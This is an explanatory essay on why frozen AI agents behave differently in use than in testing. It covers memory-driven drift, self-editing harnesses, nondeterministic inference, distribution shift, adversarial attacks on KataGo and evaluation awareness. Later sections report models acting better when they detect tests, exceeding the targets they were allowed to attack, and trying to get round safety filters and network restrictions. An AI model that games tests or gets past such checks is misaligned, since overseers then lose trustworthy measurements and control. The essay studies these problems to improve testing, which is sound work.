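Freezing an agent fixes its weights but leaves its memory on, so its behaviour can keep changing as its history grows. For example, two robots running snapshot 14 have identical weights, but they can reach the same crossing at the same speed and brake differently because one skidded earlier in its trip and its memory still carries traces of the skid. A change in behaviour that comes from memory or recent input, while the parameters stay the same, is called in-context adaptation.

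### One rule and two levers

Suppose an agent faces two levers, A and B, which sometimes pay out a coin. If the lever it just pulled paid out, the agent pulls it again, and otherwise it switches to the other. This rule never changes, and the agent remembers only its last pull and its result.

In one room, A pays on 80 percent of pulls and B on 20 percent. If the agent has just pulled A, there is a 0.8 chance that A paid and the agent stays with it. If it has just pulled B, there is a 0.8 chance that B failed and the agent moves to A. Either way, its next pull is A with probability 0.8. It therefore collects a coin on

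0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

of its pulls, compared with 0.5 if it chose at random. In a room where B is the better lever, the same agent pulls B 80 percent of the time. If someone swaps the levers, its preference reverses after a single pull.

Anyone watching would say that the agent had learned which lever was better. But if an engineer cleared its memory before every pull, it would only make its opening move. If that move is A, the engineer might conclude that the agent always pulls A.

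An agent with a longer memory could do better. If it counted every payout, it would eventually pull A almost every time and collect a coin on nearly 80 percent of its pulls. After a swap, though, it would take much longer to change its preference, because its long record would favour A.

### How training can produce a learner

Training can produce such a rule without anyone writing it by hand. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a network with 48 memory units on 20,000 episodes of a two-lever problem. Each episode had 100 pulls and a new pair of levers, whose payout probabilities were chosen at random between 0 and 1. Before each pull, the network received its previous choice, the payout from that choice and the number of the pull. Its memory was reset before each episode, and training adjusted its weights to increase the total payout.

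Because the levers were different every time, a fixed preference for A or B did not help. To do well, the network had to use some early pulls to test the levers and then favour the better one. Training therefore produced a second learning procedure, which works through the network's memory instead of its weights.

Wang and colleagues then set the learning rate to zero and ran new episodes. The frozen network lost less through bad choices than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms for this problem, but more than the optimal method. Without the payout as an input, it did no better than chance. These results come from the best five of 100 training configurations, but they chose the five on one set of test episodes and measured them on another. Duan and colleagues published a similar method the same year and called it RL² because one reinforcement learning algorithm trains another,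 as *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains.

OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, and it learned to adapt in the same way, although adapting was not a separate training goal. According to *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained the policy in simulations that varied the size of the cube, the strength of gravity and many other conditions. The policy was not given these conditions as input, so it had to infer them from how the cube moved.

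To see whether it did, OpenAI ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the frozen policy had to flip the cube 50 times. It eventually took about four seconds per flip, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first flip took. When OpenAI erased the policy's memory partway through, the next flip took longer, and then the policy sped up again. When OpenAI disabled one of the hand's joints, failures jumped and then gradually declined, but the policy never did quite as well as in trials where the joint was broken from the start, possibly because its memory had already adjusted to a working hand.

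OpenAI also trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. At the start of a trial, its predictions were no better than chance, but they were soon right more than 80 percent of the time.

In-context adaptation lets a frozen agent cope with some faults, but it complicates testing. The hand was much more likely to fail during its first few flips than later, so a failure rate measured in short trials would be too high for long ones. A rate measured with working joints would also be too low for a hand that had just broken.

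### Agents that change what surrounds the model

A language-model agent's weights are usually fixed, but the agent can still adapt by changing much more than its short-term memory. The agent also includes the software around the model, often called the harness, which contains the standing instructions, stored notes, tools and the code that decides when to call the model. If experience leads the agent to edit any of these, the change can last indefinitely.

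Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested four ways such agents change themselves, which are by retraining the model, storing memories, acquiring tools and reorganising their workflow (the sequence of steps they follow). Freezing the weights prevents only the retraining. Models retrained on tasks they had generated themselves became less safe, even when those tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful.

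To test the effect of memory, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through a set of software problems three times and write down strategies that had helped. They tested the agent on harmful coding requests without any notes and with its notes in the prompt. With the notes, its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The weights were the same in both tests. Some of the effect might come from having any coding advice in the prompt, rather than from what the agent had learned.

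An agent can also learn the wrong idea of success from its memories. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback on them. In one, a medical agent whose reassuring answers had received good feedback advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Across seven models, agents responded unsafely in an average of 71.8 percent of cases with memories and in none without them. Adding an instruction to treat the memories as references rather than rules reduced the rate to 51.4 percent. Because the researchers wrote the memories, these figures show how easily a misleading record can influence an agent, but not how often one would arise in normal use.

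In another experiment, a customer-service agent built up its own record over 100 simulated conversations and was tested on ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until the test after conversation 60, when it became much worse. In the ten conversations before that test, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with good ratings. This is only one simulated run, but it shows that a single event can change an agent that has passed several earlier tests.

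The tool tests consisted of 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive file and could save any tool it wrote for the job. In the second task, the archive might contain a file path designed to overwrite something elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models, agents handled the second task of a pair unsafely in 56 to 76 percent of cases, averaging 65.5 percent. Much of this was ordinary insecure programming, since the saved tool was already vulnerable in 24 to 48 percent of cases, but saving a tool lets one mistake affect many later tasks.

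Agents were even worse at screening other people's tools. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.28 percent of them. Even when told to check for safety first, it refused only 69 percent.

For the workflow test, an automatic search ran for 20 rounds to find a better way to organise an agent's work on programming problems. The resulting workflow made three independent attempts and combined them into one answer. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed attempt, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one.

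These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. Agents can also change in more ways now. *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* (Paul, 2026) describes two systems published in 2026. In Meta-Harness, a coding agent reads the code, scores and logs of earlier harness versions, then proposes new harness code. HyperAgents can edit and rerun its entire program, including the part that makes the edits.

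Paul designed a controller that was meant to be easier to audit. It chooses among 729 combinations of settings for a frozen model, covering its prompt, tools, memory, planning, checking and number of steps, and learns from the results which combination to use. He compared two versions of it with a fixed setup that he had optimised beforehand. The fixed setup did better than both in seven of the nine pairings of model and task. In one of these, it succeeded on 96 percent of office-software tasks, compared with 60 and 62 percent for the controllers. Running the controllers for 300 episodes instead of 60 raised their success rates only to between 61 and 65 percent. Paul attributes the gap to the number of combinations they had to search. The study is small, but it suggests that an agent that learns which settings to use with a frozen model can do worse than one whose settings are also fixed.

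An agent can also get worse if it adopts whichever change scores best. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests GUARD, a method that accepts a harness edit only after weighing what it gains against what it breaks. On 236 test tasks, the original harness scored 65.81 percent on average across five subject areas. Automatically adopting the winning edit reduced this to 56.11 percent, while GUARD scored 66.46 percent. Screening the edits therefore prevented a large loss but improved on the original harness by less than one percentage point.

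### Changes that nobody calls learning

An agent can also behave differently because someone else has changed part of it. Companies that sell access to language models sometimes replace a model but keep its name. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Accuracy on questions about whether a number was prime fell from 84 to 51 percent. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, partly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The code inside those marks was not necessarily worse, but an agent that ran the model's answers without removing them would have stopped working.

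A company can also accidentally change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025.

One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8 percent of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16 percent of requests. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

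Another fault began on 25 August and occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The third was a bug that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. An earlier workaround had hidden this bug until Anthropic, believing it had fixed the underlying problem, removed the workaround. Whether the bug appeared depended on details such as how many requests the server was handling together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

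Anthropic tests models before release and tries changes on small groups of users first, but its evaluations missed these faults. It says the evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It planned to make the evaluations more sensitive and to run them continuously on the systems customers use. A test on a correctly configured server would still have measured the model accurately, but not the service some customers were getting.

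A robot with fixed weights can also behave differently when its equipment changes. For the cube project, OpenAI retested an unchanged policy from an earlier project that used the same type of robot hand to turn a block. The policy had originally averaged 18.8 turns in a row, but it averaged 4.0 on the newer setup, presumably because the hardware had changed. Each average comes from only ten trials, but the difference is large.

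### Identical inputs, different outputs

Even if nobody changes anything, a language model can give different answers to the same question, usually because the software picks each token at random from the model's probabilities. Setting the temperature to zero should prevent this, because the software then always picks the most probable token.

In practice, fixing the weights often doesn't fix the behaviour. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes asking a model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City".

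The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰. But 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how it divides up the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one ranks higher. The answer to one person's question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

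Hardware also affects a model's behaviour. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that different graphics processors add numbers in different orders. It cites a study by Yuan and colleagues in which a model's accuracy on a mathematics exam varied by up to 9 percent across 12 combinations of hardware and settings. The exam has only 30 questions, so 9 percent is about three answers.

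Cooper and colleagues also found a simpler cause of apparent differences between processors. The software for one model automatically added the date to the model's instructions. When their tests ran past midnight, the instructions changed, which could make otherwise matching results differ on more than a third of prompts.

Engineers can remove these variations by making the server always add numbers in the same order. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. This change also slows the server. In a separate test by Thinking Machines Lab, a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent with a later version. These methods guarantee the same answer only on the same type of processor. Cooper and colleagues' method gave identical results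 on three types, but only for the part of the computation that it replaced.

This variation is often tolerable for estimating a failure rate, provided the servers are about as busy during the test as they will be in use. It is a bigger problem for replaying an accident, because small differences accumulate. If an agent calls a model 100 times and each call has a 0.8 percent chance of going differently, only about 45 percent of replays will match the original throughout.

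Variation between runs also makes the effect of a change harder to measure. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison by Liu and Han of seven models in three coding harnesses. Changing the harness typically reversed the result, whether pass or fail, on 13 percent of difficult tasks, but rerunning the same agent also reversed 13 percent. If engineers edit a prompt and see some failures turn into passes, they need to rerun the old version several times before they credit the edit.

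### What to record and hold fixed

A result such as "no collisions in 2,995 trips" refers to a definite system only if the testers record what they tested and keep it the same for as long as they rely on the result. They should record:

- the weights, identified by a checksum (a short code computed from a file, which almost certainly changes if the file does), or for a rented model, the provider and the exact version name
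- the processors and software that run the model, including the precision of its arithmetic and how it groups requests
- the temperature and other settings that control randomness
- the full text of the instructions, including anything that software inserts, such as the date
- the version of each tool, what it has permission to do and which data it can read
- the code that connects the model to its tools and memory, including its limits on steps and the way it combines answers
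- the contents of the memory at the start, and the rules for adding to it, searching it and clearing it
- for a robot, its sensors and motors and how often it makes a decision
- the test tasks and the program or people that scored them

Liu and colleagues propose a similar record for company agents. If nobody has confirmed which model a provider is running, they list the model's identity as unverified. They have not yet tested whether keeping such records improves results.

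Testers can't hold some conditions fixed, such as the load on a server or the contents of a live website. They can vary these deliberately instead, as the warehouse engineers did when they wet the floor.

### Testing whole histories

Memory is the hardest item on the list to hold fixed, because people often want an agent to remember things. Engineers can still analyse an agent whose memory changes, but they have to test it on whole histories instead of single inputs.

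Mathematically, a frozen agent with a large memory isn't very different from a learning agent. If the learning rule σ is fixed, the agent's action probabilities, σ(*h*)(*h*), depend only on the history *h*, whether the past affects them through the weights or through memory. Testers need to know how much of the past can affect the next action, and whether the engineers can erase its influence.

The two-lever rule depends only on the last pull, so four tests cover it completely: A paid, A failed, B paid and B failed. An agent that remembered all its pulls could have any of 4⁹⁹ histories, or about 4 × 10⁵⁹, before its hundredth pull. Proving how an agent will behave is difficult for the same reason, because the contents of its memory have to be treated as part of the system's state. That is easy with four possible memories, but a language-model agent's notes can contain almost any text.

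The warehouse robots start each trip with an empty memory, so each trip is a complete history and the 2,995 trips count as separate trials. Suppose the operator instead lets them keep their memories for 30 days, at 100 trips a day. A complete history is then 3,000 trips long, which is longer than the whole original test. The engineers would have to treat each month as one trial, starting it from the same memory and running it in the range of conditions the robots will meet. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one month in 100 includes a serious failure, they would need 299 months without one, most of which they would probably have to simulate.

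The tests also have to run for as long as the agent will keep its memory in use. The customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues studied, for example, would have passed a test of 50 conversations. Engineers can save some work by copying the memory at intervals, running a standard set of tests from each copy and then discarding whatever the tests added. This would show roughly when the behaviour changed, but only for the memories that built up in those runs. A customer who set out to mislead the agent could leave it with a very different memory.

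## Why can a tested agent behave differently in use?

A frozen robot follows the same policy in the warehouse as in the test area, but it may encounter different situations there, so its collision rate may differ. If the engineers know how much the two places differ, they can calculate an upper bound on the difference between the two collision rates.

Think of a trip as everything that happens from departure to delivery, including what the robot observes and does. Let *P*(*A*) be the probability that a trip in the test area belongs to some set *A* of possible trips, and *Q*(*A*) the same probability for the warehouse. The total variation distance between the two places is the largest difference between these probabilities for any set:

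*d* = max |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|.

Trips that include a collision are one such set, so the two collision rates differ by at most *d*. If snapshot 14 collides on 0.1 percent of test trips and *d* is 0.02, it could collide on up to 2.1 percent of warehouse trips.

The real rate can come very close to that limit. Suppose that 98 percent of warehouse trips are just like test trips, but on the other 2 percent the robot meets workers carrying ladders, which the test area never had. If the robot hits the ladder every time, its collision rate is

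0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02098,

about 21 times the tested rate. If it hits only one ladder in 100, the rate is 0.00118, barely above the tested one. The test trips can't tell the engineers which of these is nearer the truth.

Tiny differences also add up over a trip. Suppose the robot observes something different in the warehouse from what it would have observed in testing after only one decision in 90,000. A trip has 1,800 decisions, so up to 2 percent of trips will differ from test trips at some point.

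Engineers can easily show that *d* is large, but to show that it is small, they would have to compare the two places on every possible set of trips. They could instead ask only how often a warehouse trip includes something that the test area lacked. Before release, a person could push a cart carrying the robot's sensors around the warehouse. If 2,995 cart trips include nothing unfamiliar, the share of unfamiliar trips is below 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence, provided that the engineers can recognize an unfamiliar situation.

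For a frozen agent, *d* depends only on the surroundings. If the agent kept learning, changes in its own policy would add to the difference.

### Conditions the test left out

Snapshot 14 learned in a simulator, which differs from any real floor. Behdin and colleagues list the usual reasons: friction, mass and inertia are hard to model precisely, rendered images don't match what a camera sees, and real sensors have noise and delays. Even two real machines of the same type can differ, as OpenAI's retest of its block-turning policy suggested.

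The standard remedy is domain randomisation. Engineers vary the simulator's settings from trip to trip so the policy has to work across a range of conditions that probably includes the real ones. Suppose the simulator draws the floor's friction evenly from 0.2 to 1.0, and friction in the warehouse is spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.6. The total variation distance is 0.875, so the earlier bound is useless. But the warehouse values make up an eighth of the simulated range. If friction is the only difference, the warehouse collision rate is at most eight times the simulated rate, which it would reach if every simulated collision happened within that eighth. A policy that collides on one simulated trip in 10,000 would then collide on at most eight in 10,000 real trips.

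This guarantee weakens quickly as engineers randomise more settings. With five independent settings that each cover eight times the real range, the factor is 8⁵, or 32,768. Randomisation also can't prepare a robot for anything the simulator can't represent. For example, varying the friction won't prepare a robot for ladders if the simulator has none.

Behdin and colleagues see the gap between simulation and reality as evidence for learning after deployment. They point out that even policies trained with sophisticated transfer methods need real-world data to perform reliably. This supports using real data more strongly than it supports updating the parameters in use. In OpenAI's cube project, one of the two works they cite, the weights stayed fixed and the policy adapted using its memory. Engineers can also let a robot practise on a real floor before release, then freeze and test it. Better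 methods have reduced the amount of real practice needed. In a grasping task that Behdin and colleagues mention, it fell from 580,000 samples to 5,000.

Learning in use would help most with differences that affect every trip, such as a slippery floor, and least with rare ones, such as ladders, because the robot would have to encounter several ladders before it learned anything about them.

Sometimes the test differs from use because the testers measured the wrong thing. Epic Systems, a hospital software company, has a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5.

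Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and got 0.63. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the difference. Epic had used billing records to decide who had sepsis, and different hospitals bill differently. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by flagging patients doctors already suspected of having sepsis. In Michigan, it raised alerts on almost one patient in five, and only 12 percent of those patients went on to have sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but his team defined sepsis differently.

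Continued learning would not have fixed this, because more training on billing records would have made the model better at predicting billing records.

Differences between hospitals also mattered. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUROC of 0.65. The heterogeneity index was 99.7 percent, meaning almost all the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance.

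Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past records before they switch it on. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had done so. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The improvement can't all be credited to local tuning, because Epic had also changed the type of model and corrected earlier faults.

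Even after tuning, no single threshold suited every hospital. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise alerts at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. A hospital can find its own threshold by running the model silently before any clinician relies on the alerts. In the 2026 study, the old version silently scored every patient while the new one raised the alerts.

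### Mistakes that lead somewhere new

The warehouse engineers could run snapshot 14 silently too, by having it compute commands on the cart while a person steers. This would show how it responds to real ladders. But because the cart goes where the person pushes it, the test would not show how snapshot 14 responds in the places where its own commands would have taken it.

An agent that learns by copying people has the same problem. Suppose engineers train a robot on recordings of a skilled driver, then test it on recordings they had held back and find that it picks a wrong command with probability ε. The driver always kept to the middle of the aisle, so no recording shows how to steer away from a shelf ten centimetres to the left. In the worst case, one wrong command takes the robot somewhere unfamiliar, and every later command is wrong too.

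On a trip of *H* decisions, the probability that the first mistake comes at decision *t* is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. That mistake ruins *H* − *t* + 1 decisions, counting itself. When ε is very small, the expected number of wrong decisions is therefore about

ε × (*H* + (*H* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*H*(*H* + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the trip's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) credits this analysis to Ross and Bagnell, who showed in 2010 that the loss is at most of the order of ε*H*² and can never exceed *H*.

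If ε is one in a million and a trip has 1,800 decisions, the robot makes about 1.6 wrong decisions per trip on average. If it recovered immediately from each mistake, the average would be 0.0018, about 900 times lower. Doubling the trip's length quadruples the first figure but only doubles the second. An engineer who looked only at the score on recordings could not tell which figure applied.

The same paper proves that no learning method can avoid this quadratic growth in error without further assumptions, even if the learner explores the environment itself while the expert tells it what to do. The proof uses an environment constructed to make mistakes compound. Mistakes usually compound less in a warehouse, where a robot that drifts to the left can steer back. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) shows that a learner can do better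 if it knows how its environment responds to each action, as it would with a perfect simulator.

Learning in use would address the cause directly by giving the robot experience of the places it actually reaches, but it can also get that experience before release. The engineers can let the copying robot drive in a simulator or the test area, ask a human driver what to do in each situation it gets into, and add the answers to the training data. Snapshot 14 learned by trial and error on its own simulated trips, so it has already practised getting out of trouble it caused.

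The robot was also in control throughout all 2,995 test trips, so the measured rate includes any compounding. The engineers could no longer rely on that rate if the operator later assigned the robot much longer routes. They can measure recovery separately by starting the robot at an awkward angle or too close to a shelf and counting the decisions it needs to get back on course. If it needs 20 on average, the expected number of wrong decisions falls from 1.6 per trip to about 0.036.

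### People and opponents respond

The robots' behaviour can change how workers in the warehouse behave. Suppose that snapshot 14 collides once in every 100 times that somebody steps in front of it, and at no other time. In the test area, workers are wary of it and step in front of it on one trip in 20, so it collides on 0.05 percent of trips. After a few weeks in the warehouse, the workers notice that the robots nearly always stop, and they step out on one trip in five. The collision rate rises to 0.2 percent, twice the operator's limit, although the policy has not changed.

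Researchers call this performative prediction when it happens to a predictive model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines it as a distribution shift caused by deploying the model. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), it occurs whenever predictions concern people. The worry is older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Three later scholars replied that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, some forecast will equal the outcome it causes.

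Whether a learning system reaches a forecast that comes true depends on how strongly people react to its forecasts. Suppose an app forecasts a delay of *x* minutes on a bridge, some drivers choose another route, and the actual delay is 30 − 0.5*x*. A forecast of 30 minutes produces a delay of 15. If the app learns by using each day's delay as the next forecast, the forecasts run 30, 15, 22.5, 18.75 and settle at 20, where the forecast matches the actual delay.

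Now suppose that drivers react three times as strongly, so the delay is 50 − 1.5*x*. A fixed forecast of 20 would still come true. But if an app starts at 30 and learns from experience, its forecasts get worse, going to 5, then 42.5, and from then on swinging between no delay and 50 minutes.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a learner can always make accurate predictions efficiently, however those predictions affect the data, but shows that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge more interest and thereby cause the default, which makes the prediction correct but leaves both worse off.

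A sepsis alert can fail in the opposite way. If it leads to early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the records show a false alarm, and a model trained on those records would learn to treat the warning signs as harmless. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, so any such effect was probably small at those hospitals. Silent running can't reveal this effect, because staff don't see the alerts and so can't respond to them. For the same reason, the engineers would need to pilot the robots in ordinary service, long enough for the workers to get used to them.

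An opponent who wants the agent to fail can do far more damage. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then captures the ring because KataGo fails to detect the threat. Human experts have learned to beat KataGo this way without a computer's help.

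KataGo's record against ordinary opponents did not reveal this, because such positions hardly ever arise in ordinary play. In the earlier bound, the distance between normal games and games against the adversary is close to 1. Freezing also helps the attacker, who can practise against an agent that doesn't change and then use the same attack against every copy.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was already in use, as KataGo's developer had begun to include ring positions in its training games. For the second, the team trained the attacker and the defender against each other in nine alternating rounds. For the third, they built a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. They then trained new adversaries against each defence. KataGo examines more possible continuations, called visits, when given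 more time, and is superhuman from about 64 visits per move.

| Defender | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| The same | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with more such training | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
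| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same new ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had already trained against. But the new attack that won 81 percent of games took less than 5 percent of the computing used to train the defender. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. A person who understood one would have little trouble with the others, but KataGo had to learn each one almost from scratch.

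Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender might do better if it could update itself during use, while the attacker is still learning. They found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, and in the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. A KataGo that learned during use would therefore probably stop losing to an attack that opponents kept repeating, but only after losing some games. The nine rounds were already a similar contest, and the defender they produced still lost to the next new attacker. Opponents could also corrupt an agent that learns from them.

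Developers can measure this risk before release by attacking the agent themselves. They can report the least computing that any of their successful attacks needed, and how much search by the defender that attack could overcome, rather than a failure rate. Someone else may still find an attack that needs less computing.

### Agents that can tell a test from use

A language model may also behave differently in use because it can tell when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This can happen even if nobody has planted a hidden trigger, because tests often have recognisable features, such as an oddly convenient opportunity to misbehave.

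Suppose a model does something harmful on 5 percent of the tasks it classifies as real and on none of those it classifies as tests. It correctly identifies 80 percent of tests and mistakes 10 percent of real tasks for tests. Its failure rate is then 0.2 × 5 = 1 percent in testing and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 percent in use. Testing can also overstate the failure rate, since a model may misbehave in a simulation because nothing there has consequences.

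Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, then asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it looked like part of a benchmark. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies did better than that company's older ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall.

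These scores also put a lower limit on the total variation distance. If two collections of transcripts are a distance *d* apart, no method of telling them apart can have an AUROC above

1 − (1 − *d*)²/2.

An AUROC of 0.89 is possible only if *d*, the distance between these tests and these real conversations, is at least about 0.53. A distance that large allows a failure rate in use more than 50 percentage points above the tested one, so knowing it gives no useful guarantee. But Li and colleagues had to use public conversations, and a company's own traffic might be easier or harder to tell from its tests.

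The measurement is easily distorted. Questions that worked well for one model could lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08. The models' judgments also depended partly on which AI had written the replies, which accounted for 11.25 percent of the variation in their scores on real conversations. A company that compares its new model's test transcripts with an older model's real conversations may therefore be measuring the difference between the two models.

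A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so without being asked, so researchers also look for unprompted signs of awareness. Remarks in a model's visible reasoning are the easiest signs to find, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked at activations instead. In all six models it studied, a linear probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but not that the models use it.

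Training can make a model more aware that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported an experimental training run in which this evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. They also found evidence that a model behaved better because it believed it was being tested. If training makes a model both better behaved and more aware of tests, its test scores will exaggerate the improvement. Li and colleagues cite a larger rise, from 20 to 80 percent, during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also cite Schoen and Nitishinskaya's finding that, after training meant only to improve its abilities, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it would be graded.

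Continued learning is unlikely to stop an agent from behaving differently in use than in tests. An agent that kept learning from ratings or automatic scores would get more practice at working out what earns a good score. If every task counted equally towards its training, it would have less reason to distinguish tests from use, but it could still learn to notice when nobody was checking.

Developers now report such findings when they release a model. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the model's rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded as "significant, and not always verbalized". In the Claude Sonnet 5 card from the same month, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

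After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards used in production, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. A model that would otherwise exceed its permission might still score zero if it recognised the test.

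Suppressing the activations associated with being tested and then rerunning the test can help separate these explanations. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that model's system card, reports that the suppression made the model cooperate more with people who wanted to misuse it but changed its rates of deception and power-seeking little. Even then, it misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did normally. The experiment therefore gives some idea of how much the ordinary tests had understated the model's misbehavior. However, the method requires access to the model's activations, and changing them may affect more than the model's belief that it is being tested.

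Another way is to make the tests look more like real use. Researchers at OpenAI proposed taking real conversations, deleting the last reply and having the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend taking the conversations from a model in the same family, and reporting each test's results together with how easily models recognise it as a test.

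Companies can also watch a model do real work before releasing it to the public. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulated deployment using more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic monitored its own employees' use of Claude Opus 5 and found occasional attempts by the model to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain improper access to a service. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses, which could still mean almost 100 per million. Because the tasks were real, they gave the model fewer signs that it was being tested. But employees may use a model differently from the public, and monitoring may miss some attempts.

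## What is lost when an agent stops learning?

A frozen robot keeps the settings that suited it at release, and these gradually become wrong as its wheels wear down. A robot that keeps learning can adjust to the wear, but it also adjusts to errors in its own measurements. The loss from freezing therefore depends on how fast the right settings change and how accurately the robot can measure them.

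### Drift against noise

Suppose the warehouse robot pulls slightly to one side and corrects this with a constant steering offset, measured in degrees. As the wheels wear, the correct offset changes between trips by a random amount with average zero and variance *q*. After each trip, the robot estimates the correct offset from how far it strayed off its path. Each estimate has a random error with variance *r*.

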